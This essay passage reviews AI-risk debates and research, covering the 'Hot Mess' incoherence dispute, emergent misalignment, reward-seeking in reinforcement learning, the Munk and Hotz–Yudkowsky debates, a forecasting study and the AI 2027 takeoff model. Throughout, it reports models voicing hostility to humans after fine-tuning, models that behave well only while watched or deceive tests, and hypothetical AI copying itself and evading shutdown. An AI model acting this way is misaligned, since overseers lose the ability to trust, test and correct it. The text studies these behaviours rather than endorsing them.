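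The LessWrong user RobertM criticized this inference in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which rarely makes mistakes but has an incoherence of almost exactly 1. He saw no reason to feel safe around such a model. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He also thought the paper stressed the few results in which larger models were less coherent, when in most experiments coherence stayed the same or improved.

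Sohl-Dickstein replied that the first model would be much better to have, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would differ between copies and would not last long. On model size, he pointed to a robust link between intelligence and incoherence in two of three settings. This defence is weak because those two settings are his own 2023 survey and the small models that imitated an optimizer, while the setting that used real language models gave mixed results.

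RobertM is right about the chess argument. Kasparov's rare blunders presumably varied from game to game, so his errors were highly incoherent by Hägele and colleagues' measure, yet he still won. They measured only how a system fails, but predicting the result of a contest requires knowing how well it pursues its aim when it succeeds. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged the distinction and said he expected models to get better at achieving what they were trained to achieve, but he was asking what happens when they fail.

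That question still matters for risk because many takeover scenarios require an AI to work against people over thousands of steps, perhaps in many copies at once. Unwanted behaviour that points in a different direction each time would not add up to a takeover. If the experiments generalize, a takeover of this kind is somewhat less likely on long tasks.

There are three reasons to doubt that the experiments' results generalize very far. The first is that bias can be calculated only where there is a known right answer, so the experiments provide little evidence about hidden goals. RobertM complained that the paper ruled out deceptive AI by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein answered that deception would show up as bias, since a deceptive AI would consistently bring about something nobody wanted. That is true by definition, but an AI that behaved well during tests to avoid detection would answer the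 multiple-choice questions correctly and show no bias.

The cause of the main finding is also uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, longer reasoning would go with more scattered errors in any model, because of the questions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that "incoherence" groups together failures with different causes and remedies.

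The experiments date from the summer of 2025, and companies have since worked hard on long tasks. A commenter on RobertM's post found it strange to expect less coherence from an industry competing to make AI work for longer without losing track. Sohl-Dickstein's answer was that companies are reducing the total number of errors, not deliberately changing the mix of bias and variance. But whether an AI could carry out a long plan depends on the total, and by April 2026 AI could complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time.

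The dispute between Sohl-Dickstein and RobertM rested on the same disagreement about method that had divided both Hanson and Ngo from Yudkowsky. Sohl-Dickstein expected measured trends in small systems to predict superintelligence better than thought experiments do, and told RobertM he did not expect to persuade him of this. RobertM thought no trend in the behaviour of small models could reveal much about the inner workings of a superhuman one.

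The exchange improved the work. One of the paper's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", which became "error-incoherence" in the later version. The researchers also rewrote their blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the original post, saying that they had written it much more hastily than the paper even though more people would read it.

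### Effects of training that nobody planned

In February 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues published clear evidence, in *Emergent Misalignment*, that training can change a model's behaviour in ways its designers do not foresee. They trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the code's author did not mention to the user. The training data contained nothing about politics, violence or the future of humanity. When asked open questions unrelated to programming, the trained model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice, and it did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security, so the meaning of the examples, and not only the code, seems to have mattered.

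Before publication, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real results as very surprising. Their ratings are better evidence of unpredictability than a surprised reaction afterwards, because they did not know which results were real.

Emergent misalignment only partly fits either side's view. The model was inconsistent, since most of its answers were normal, but its bad answers had a common theme. Suppose a hostile answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, and the model is hostile a fifth of the time. Its error is then 0.2, of which 0.04 is bias squared and 0.16 is variance, so its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 80%. A model can therefore have high incoherence even when its failures are all of the same kind.

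Researchers have since tried to predict such effects instead of discovering them. Much of this work concerns reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward in training and acts accordingly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. A model might see that it could cheat on a programming test, conclude that the grader would probably notice, and solve the problem properly. This model is seeking reward without hacking, and it may behave well only while it believes someone is checking. Two models could therefore behave identically in every test but differently outside testing.

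*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, uses a mathematical toy model to explain why training might favour reward-seeking. A habit that helps in only one kind of task gets reinforced only there, while thinking about reward can help in every task. If a developer trains a model ten times in each of a hundred environments, a local habit has ten chances to be reinforced and a general strategy has a thousand. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough. A commenter objected that arithmetic is useful in many environments too, and nobody would call arithmetic reward-seeking. So the argument explains why general strategies spread, but it doesn't show that the dominant strategy will be one that people should worry about.

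Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to put such arguments into a form that others can measure. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. As a simplified example, suppose a tenth of a model's attempts show some trait and earn an average reward of 0.9, the others earn 0.6, and each round of training repeats attempts in proportion to their reward. The trait's share rises from 10% to 46% after five rounds and to 87% after ten, even if nobody meant to reward it. Real training is more complicated, and the researchers checked their framework across several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work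 across environments, such as seeking reward.

If the framework holds up, developers could measure these pressures early in training and change the ones that favour unwanted traits. This kind of foresight is more modest than what Yudkowsky's chess argument claims, but people could check it. However, someone must first decide which traits to look for. A developer training a model to write insecure code would probably not have thought to measure its hostility to humans.

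The evidence on reward-seeking is unsettled. In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a student who writes as vigji tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Perhaps Olmo's training was shorter or less varied, which would fit the framework's prediction. But this explains a result that is already known, and it would be more convincing as a prediction about the next model.

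## Three formats in 2023: a stage debate, a podcast debate and a structured study

Researchers can test claims about reward-seeking by training another model, but nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will wipe out humanity. People who disagree about that need another way to compare their reasons, and in 2023 they tried three formats. In April and May, 22 forecasters and AI specialists spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. In June, four researchers debated in front of an audience in Toronto, and in August, Yudkowsky argued with the hacker George Hotz on a podcast.

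### The Munk Debate

The motion on 22 June was "AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, spoke for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. The hall was sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements followed.

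Karl von Wendt, who supported the motion and said he was heavily biased, gives the fullest summary of the arguments in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). In his account, the two speakers for the motion had almost identical views. They thought superhuman AI was possible fairly soon, that it would seek power, and that intelligence would not make it benevolent. Bengio expected superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years, and said ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind about how far away it was.

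LeCun and Mitchell disagreed with each other about a good deal. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future, although important elements were still missing. He argued that people would build it to be docile, and that good people would have better AI than bad people. Mitchell thought AI would stay below human level for a long time and had no will of its own. She considered talk of extinction a distraction from the harm AI was already doing.

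These objections need different answers, because Mitchell's implies that there was nothing dangerous to control, while LeCun's makes safety depend on engineers succeeding. LeCun's argument assumes that developers can tell whether a system is docile, and later experiments on emergent misalignment count against that. Mitchell also said that a superintelligent AI would be clever enough to understand what people really want. A commenter on von Wendt's post wished someone had given the obvious reply that an AI could understand what people want without caring about it.

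AI's later results in mathematics count against Mitchell's view of its abilities. They don't show that AI will seek power, which she disputed in the other half of her case. LeCun apparently predicted that large language models would soon be obsolete, but the leading systems of late 2026 are still built on them.

Recursive self-improvement hardly came up in the stage debate. According to von Wendt, nobody on the stage argued for foom, and the motion didn't require anyone to. The motion also didn't define how likely a catastrophe has to be to count as a threat, so someone in the audience who thought the risk was 1% could reasonably have voted either way. Tegmark put the risk above 10%. LeCun compared it to the risk of being wiped out by an asteroid, which Tegmark put at about one in 100 million. Those figures differ by a factor of at least ten million.

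The speakers also had little time to explain where their numbers came from. Von Wendt's summary originally said that Bengio had put the existential risk at 10 to 50%. Bengio wrote to correct this, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety. Even a sympathetic writer with a recording misunderstood the number, so many people in the hall could have too.

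### What the vote could measure

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% still supported it, but Munk Debates declared the opponents the winners by a three-point swing.

Even the swing may not be real. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and von Wendt did not know how many people had answered. With 500 replies, the usual margin of error would be about four percentage points. People who reply to an email may also differ from those who don't. If 670 people supported the motion and 330 opposed it throughout, replies from 40% of the supporters and 46% of the opponents would put support at 64% in the second vote, without anyone having changed their mind.

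A net swing also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. A three-point swing could mean that three people in every hundred switched sides, or that 20 went one way and 17 the other. Organisers can find out by matching each person's answers from before and after, as Kestin and Soares (2026) did in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. At the event, held at Harvard in March 2026, Soares argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and Kestin questioned him on stage and raised objections. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest did not change theirs.

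Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers have the most to learn, so they could be responding sensibly to good arguments, but they are also the least able to spot bad ones. A matched survey therefore measures persuasion much better than the Munk vote, but it can't show whether the speaker was right.

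The Munk commentators mostly thought the other side had offered no evidence. Von Wendt accused LeCun and Mitchell of relying on rules of thumb, such as the idea that people have always feared new technology. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, in *Munk debate on AI commentary*, found the case for an existential threat largely speculative and complained that Tegmark had given no credible mechanism for AI causing extinction. One commenter on von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points but still moved towards Bengio, because the commenter already knew those points. A vote that measures changes of opinion would count this as a success for Bengio's side.

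### Hotz, Yudkowsky and the question of timing

Hotz and Yudkowsky debated for 90 minutes without a vote, and the moderator, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, mostly let them talk. Hotz began by conceding that recursive self-improvement was possible and that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. But he denied that an AI could suddenly take off inside a server farm and kill everyone with microscopic machines made of diamond, a technology Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could invent. Like Thorstad, Hotz thought this was an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence.

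Yudkowsky replied that the danger didn't depend on such speed. A large enough gap between AI and humans would be dangerous however long it took to open up. Hotz kept returning to the timing. He argued that if superintelligence was decades away, people could use the time to learn how to control it, and that politicians would want to know whether they had one year, ten years or a thousand. Yudkowsky said the timing was much harder to predict than the end point. He also said extra time wouldn't solve the problem, because he had seen the people working on it and didn't expect them to succeed.

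Hotz was right that timing matters. Yudkowsky wanted international control of AI chips, which would take years to negotiate. Yudkowsky's answer depends on a second claim, that many more years of research would still fail, which neither man examined closely. But Hotz inferred too much from the uncertainty. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* criticizes him for arguing that because nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, it must be decades away. He was sure it would not arrive within ten years, though he allowed that AI might surpass people at every task in that time. That period ends in 2033, and after the progress of 2025 and 2026 it would be hard to share his confidence.

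Hotz and Yudkowsky debated foom only briefly. Hotz had come prepared to argue against a foom within ten years, and he said several times that they agreed it wouldn't happen. Yudkowsky repeatedly replied that he hadn't agreed, and that he just didn't consider it a crux because AI could kill everyone without it. When Hotz asked about AIs rewriting their own source code, Yudkowsky said he no longer used that argument, since people found it hard to believe and he didn't need it. Soares and Bensinger had said much the same the year before.

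*Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* says the two men passed over foom too quickly, and this seems right. Foom was a crux only for Hotz, who was optimistic because he thought people would have time to respond. Yudkowsky could expect a catastrophe either way. To change Hotz's mind, he would have had to defend a fast takeoff or show that a slow one would be just as deadly. He asserted the second, but they changed the subject before he argued for it.

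### Opaque networks and the prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky compared people to planets and the AIs that might help people to moons. He compared other AIs to suns, which he said no number of planets and moons could outweigh. Hotz asked why the powerful AIs would all be on the same side, given that humans fight wars against each other. This led them to discuss the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

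In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. For example, each might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting then earns a player more points whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1, although they could have had 3 by cooperating. In the one-shot version they play only once, so neither can punish the other later.

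Yudkowsky expected superintelligent AIs to find a way to cooperate, because they would all gain from it. Hotz thought this was impossible because of how AI systems are built. A program that can read another program's source code can sometimes prove that the other will cooperate, and researchers at MIRI had shown that this works for a simple kind of program called a modal agent. But Hotz expected AI to consist of enormous tables of numbers that nobody can interpret, and he didn't see how two such systems could prove anything comparable about each other. Yudkowsky thought these systems might become capable enough to rewrite themselves, and could then look very different.

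Hotz is right so far about what AI looks like, since the leading systems are still opaque networks. But AIs may not need proofs to cooperate. People can't read each other's brains, yet they cooperate through contracts, reputation and the expectation of meeting again. Two copies of one model could also predict that they would make the same choice, which would give each a reason to cooperate.

If Hotz is right that AIs can never trust each other, they would not form a united front against humanity, and people might be able to use some AIs to defend themselves against others. But people would need AIs that reliably took their side, and the prisoner's dilemma gives no reason to expect any. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* points out that AIs can refuse to cooperate with each other without being friendly to humans. Hotz ended by imagining AIs that fight each other endlessly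 over resources. He thought they would go after easier targets than people first, such as Jupiter. When Patel asked why they wouldn't come for people afterwards, Hotz again relied on timing, saying it would be slow and a problem for future generations.

### What viewers objected to

Most of the published complaints were about how Hotz and Yudkowsky argued. Daniel Miessler, a writer who found Yudkowsky's case compelling, was frustrated that they never isolated their disagreements. In *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate* (2023), he proposed that debaters find a disagreement, state a position on it, listen to the rebuttal, and decide whether that settles the matter before continuing or moving on. He thought the two had mostly restated their positions. He believed Hotz had lost, because Hotz's argument was hard to work out.

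Hotz chose most of the topics and tended to change the subject once Yudkowsky had answered, even when the answer was weak enough to be worth challenging. Viewers on both sides regretted this, including one who agreed with Hotz overall but wanted him to go deeper into his individual points. The debate did persuade at least one viewer, who said it had changed his forecast for human-level AI from 1–3 years away to nearly 10.

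The two men also relied heavily on analogies, including planets, aliens, corporations and Covid. Hotz brought up Kasparov's game against an online crowd, which Yudkowsky had used in arguing against Chollet. Hotz thought the crowd would easily have won with more practice. Yudkowsky answered that no group of people could beat Stockfish 15, a chess program, however much they practised. Both could be right, but neither showed that the chess comparison applies to research or war.

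The worst exchange was about how AI would kill everyone. Hotz asked for details and whether they involved the diamond machines. Yudkowsky said an AI would use such technology, though his argument didn't need it and mentioning it might lose him some listeners. Hotz said designing the machines would be too hard a search problem. Yudkowsky asked how he knew, and they repeated their arguments without making progress. Yudkowsky's supporters considered the question unfair, because a skeptic can always find an implausible step in a detailed story and then treat the danger as gone.

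They have a point. Suppose an AI has ten independent ways to cause a catastrophe, each with a 3% chance of working. The total risk is about 26%, and ruling out one of them only lowers it to 24%. But if all ten depend on one assumption, such as that the AI will have goals opposed to ours, refuting that assumption removes the whole risk. Hotz would have done better to attack an assumption that all the stories share. Yudkowsky can't expect skeptics to accept his conclusion if it doesn't depend on any of the examples he gives. The chess argument was meant to get around this problem, but both men stopped discussing it as they speculated about what the AI would do.

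### Hotz's account the next day

The next day, Hotz wrote a short post, *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), in which he suggested that the crux was whether AIs will look more like formal systems or like inscrutable matrices of numbers. He was glad to have found a real point of disagreement in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which he was 99% sure complex real-world systems can't solve. He accepted MIRI's result for modal agents but noted that it assumes each program can read the other's source code, which is the last thing he would show someone he was negotiating with.

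The post also lays out the numbers behind Hotz's case for slow progress more clearly than he did on air. He estimated that all the machines in the world could do 2 zettaflops, or 2 × 10²¹ calculations a second, and that all human brains together could do 160,000 zettaflops. The machines would need about 16 doublings to catch up, which would take around 64 years if their total capacity doubled every four years. Hotz expected machines to take over the world's work gradually, until the economy doubled every two years instead of every 23. He thought this sounded "awesome", but that doubling every day would be scary.

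An economy that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year and becomes 32 times as large in a decade. Nothing like it has ever happened. Such growth could count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, but Christiano considered even a slow takeoff dangerous. Hotz had shown that his forecast was less extreme than foom, but he only assumed that people could cope with it.

The comparison of total computing power was also a poor guide to when AI would rival people. The world's computing power has doubled far fewer than 16 times since 2023, but AI can already do mathematics and programming that few people can do. A single system can be useful or dangerous without matching eight billion brains.

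Simple arithmetic can settle another disagreement, about the brain's energy efficiency. Hotz said on the podcast, and again in the post, that the brain is close to the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. Yudkowsky thought it was about a million times less efficient. Hotz's own total implies that each brain does about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so each calculation uses roughly 10⁻¹⁵ joules, over 300,000 times the limit for one bit. Even if every calculation erased a hundred bits, the brain would still be thousands of times above the limit. Yudkowsky's estimate was much closer, though a limit on energy use is weak evidence of how intelligent a machine can be.

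### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

The third attempt gave participants time to do such calculations. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which opponents try to agree on what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and AI experts had failed to persuade each other. Some readers had suspected that the superforecasters never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk.

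The researchers recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasons well. The other 11 participants, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists whom they expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarize each other's views before looking for cruxes.

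They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Most of this small convergence came from the concerned group, where six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4, so they were responding to the news rather than to the skeptics. Among the skeptics, the median rose slightly while the mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so whether their forecasts rose or fell overall depends on which average is used.

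Part of the difference came from the strict definition of catastrophe, since many skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill nearly everyone. But when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

Ignorance of the other side's arguments doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, both groups could list the other's main arguments fairly accurately. This is a real advantage over the podcast, where Hotz had repeatedly misstated Yudkowsky's view of foom to his face. The summaries were not perfect, though. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. (A later video, *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and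 Dean Ball on AI policy*, asks for something harder. After an ordinary debate, each speaker has to make the best case for the other's view and attack his own.)

Scientists who collaborate with their opponents on other subjects also often change their views little or not at all. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

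### The search for cruxes

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about events that might happen by 2030. They turned the best 33 into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and gave four questions around an hour. For each, the participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened.

A good crux is a question whose answer is uncertain and would change a person's estimate of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. She gives some event a 35% chance, and would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if it happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. The researchers measured how much a person could expect to learn from the answer to each question, divided that by how much they would learn from knowing for certain whether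 AI would cause a catastrophe, and called the result a percentage of the maximum. The table gives the median for some of the most informative questions, with the concerned group's figure first in each pair.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 2.43 / 0 |
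| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 2.04 / 0 |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 1.35 / 0.90 |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 0.43 / 1.15 |

Learning the answer to the question about evaluators was expected to narrow the gap between the groups the most. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the expected reduction was 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold if the evaluators found these abilities, and the concerned group would be a little less worried if the evaluators hadn't found them by 2030.

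A much better crux is possible in principle. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both think a catastrophe is 90% likely if the economy takes off by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. Alice gives such a takeoff a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They would agree almost completely once they knew whether it had happened. Nobody in the study found a crux like this, so the groups' disagreement was mostly not about what would happen by 2030. The skeptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to learn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk accounts for the whole 0.1%.

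The concerned group cared most about progress in controlling AI, while the skeptics wanted to know whether AI would seek power and whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everybody. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That makes sense if those people would do so only for good reasons, but it doesn't identify the reasons.

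Self-improvement was a weak crux as well. On a question labelled "AI writes AI", the concerned group's median probability was 10% and the skeptics' was 2%. If it happened, the concerned group's median estimate of extinction risk would be 30%, compared with about 21% if it didn't. The skeptics' would be 0.21% instead of 0.10%. On another question, "AI solving novel math problems", the concerned group gave 10% and the skeptics 20%. AI has since solved some very famous problems, but neither group had expected this to change its estimate of the risk by much.

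### A difference in outlook

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work. They also gave similar chances that AI would do something terrible within a thousand years, such as causing extinction, halving the population or making life miserable, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

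This supports Hotz on the importance of timing, which Yudkowsky wanted to set aside. Timing separates these groups more clearly than anything else the researchers measured. The median skeptic also takes the strange position that AI will be better than people at nearly all cognitive work by the end of this century, but will need another 350 years to become more powerful than they are. Some skeptics said that AI would also need physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The Forecasting Research Institute listed this gap as needing more research. Recursive self-improvement bears directly on the gap, because AI that can do nearly all cognitive work can presumably do AI research, so the skeptics would need some bottleneck to hold it back for centuries.

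Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups differed in their basic outlook. The skeptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began with the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expected humans to be in similar danger from something more intelligent. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted to see demonstrations.

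Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about what this showed. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the other side. If so, the concerned group's use of long arguments here might not reflect a general preference for them. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough.

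That objection would be stronger if the superforecasters had a good record on AI. In the 2022 tournament, their median date for AI's first Olympiad gold medal was 2035, which was ten years too late, while the experts' was five years too late. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill also comes from questions about geopolitics that resolve within two years. Their record is still a reason to listen to them about how often predicted disasters fail to happen, but it is weak evidence that their forecasts of extinction by 2100 are accurate.

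### What 22 people cannot show

With 11 people in each group, the median is one person's forecast, and one or two people can shift it. The researchers found that the ranking of most cruxes could easily be due to chance. Participants spent ten minutes or less forecasting most questions, and they never said what they would think if several surprising things happened together.

The researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly and could work together, so the results don't show what typical AI experts or superforecasters believe. The results also can't show why the two groups' outlooks differ. The skeptics were mostly professional-standard forecasters with little background in AI, while many of the concerned participants came from one fairly close community around the funder. Training, friends and personality could all contribute. The researchers noticed that the skeptics were better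 at meeting deadlines, but did not measure anyone's personality.

The study had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without talking to opponents, so nobody can separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of GPT-4. The study is good evidence that careful people can spend weeks on this question, understand each other fairly well and still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred, but weaker evidence that argument in general doesn't work. The subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), mentions "the limits of adversarial collaboration", but a study of 22 people in one spring can't show whether those limits come from the method, the question or the group. Most of the forecasts resolve in 2030, when the institute can see which side predicted the near future better.

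## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: a scenario against a thesis

The participants in the 2023 study mostly forecast single events. In April 2025, two small teams published broader accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet and could transform the world, but gradually.

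The team behind AI 2027 included Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, a leading forecaster. Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material as a story with two endings, one in which AI kills everyone. The story moves faster than any of the authors' median forecasts. When they published it, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can do virtually everything people can was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They thought 2027 was plausible enough to prepare for, and compared their work to a war game about an invasion of Taiwan.

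### From coder to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) set out the argument behind the AI 2027 scenario. They assumed that a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and asked how fast AI would then improve if the computing power used for training did not increase.

A superhuman coder does the coding work of the company's best programmer 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. People still decide which experiments to run. A superhuman AI researcher makes those decisions too. On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the company's median one. Artificial superintelligence has about the same lead over the best humans at every cognitive task.

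For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need without AI help and how much AI would speed up research on software.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Speed-up of software research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
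| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

If the speed-up climbs steadily from 25 to 250 while AI does the 19 years' worth of work, that work takes about three and a half months. The next 95 years' worth takes about two months. These figures quantify the step that Good left unstated. Each stage requires about five times as much work as the last, but research gets five to ten times faster, so progress accelerates.

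### Where the multipliers came from

The first multiplier is far below the speed-up in coding, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and think about the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that fast coders would let a company concentrate its computing power on its best project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less on mistakes (1.2 to 2) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). They subtracted a little because the copies would share blind spots. The guesses multiplied to 5.8, and they settled on 5.

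The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They rejected that figure as too high and acknowledged that it was also a reason to doubt the 5.

They replaced the 417 with two other estimates. One starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast and so have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would progress at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at the leading companies, and to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. Thirty times 22% is about 7, which they multiplied by 3 for the extra researchers, by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, and by roughly a half for the loss of diversity, to get 26.

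The other estimate comes from a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who imagined 30 copies of every colleague working 30 times as fast. On average, they expected overall progress to be about five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to get a figure for software alone, then multiplied by the same 2.5 they used in the first estimate to get 24. Because both estimates use that factor, they don't independently confirm 25. The second is also about five times what the employees estimated.

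The 250 figure depends on estimates from eight friends of the team who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median estimate was that a company where everyone chose experiments as well as the best researcher would progress 3.25 times as fast as one where everyone chose them as well as the median researcher. Two more jumps of that size multiply the speed-up by about 10. The figure therefore extends eight people's impressions of their colleagues to abilities beyond those of any colleague. The 2,000 figure is a rough extrapolation from the 250.

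The 19 years come from a simple model in which each doubling of total research to date improves AI researchers by a constant factor. If it takes 10 years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and 5 more to match the best, total research grows by half between the two. Advancing twice that distance beyond the best researcher requires total research to grow by half two more times, from 15 to about 34 years, which would take people 19 years. If the 5 years were 10, they would need 60.

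These figures imply that r, the returns to research effort, is about 4, while Tom Davidson's estimate at the time was 1.2. Progress accelerates at both values, but much less sharply at 1.2.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had a good answer to the objection that any work that resists automation limits the speed-up. That limit holds only if researchers keep running the same experiments. An AI that picks experiments three times as valuable would triple progress even if each one took as long as before. But the speed-up then depends on how much better than people an AI could be at choosing experiments, and the main evidence for that is again the survey of eight.

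AI 2027 gives an 80% range for superintelligence of June 2027 to after 2100, and since December 2025 it has included a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. The story follows a single path, so someone who reads only the story won't see this uncertainty.

### A physicist checks the model

The takeoff forecast assumes the superhuman coder arrives, and the date of its arrival came from a separate model. In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long examination of that model's code, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

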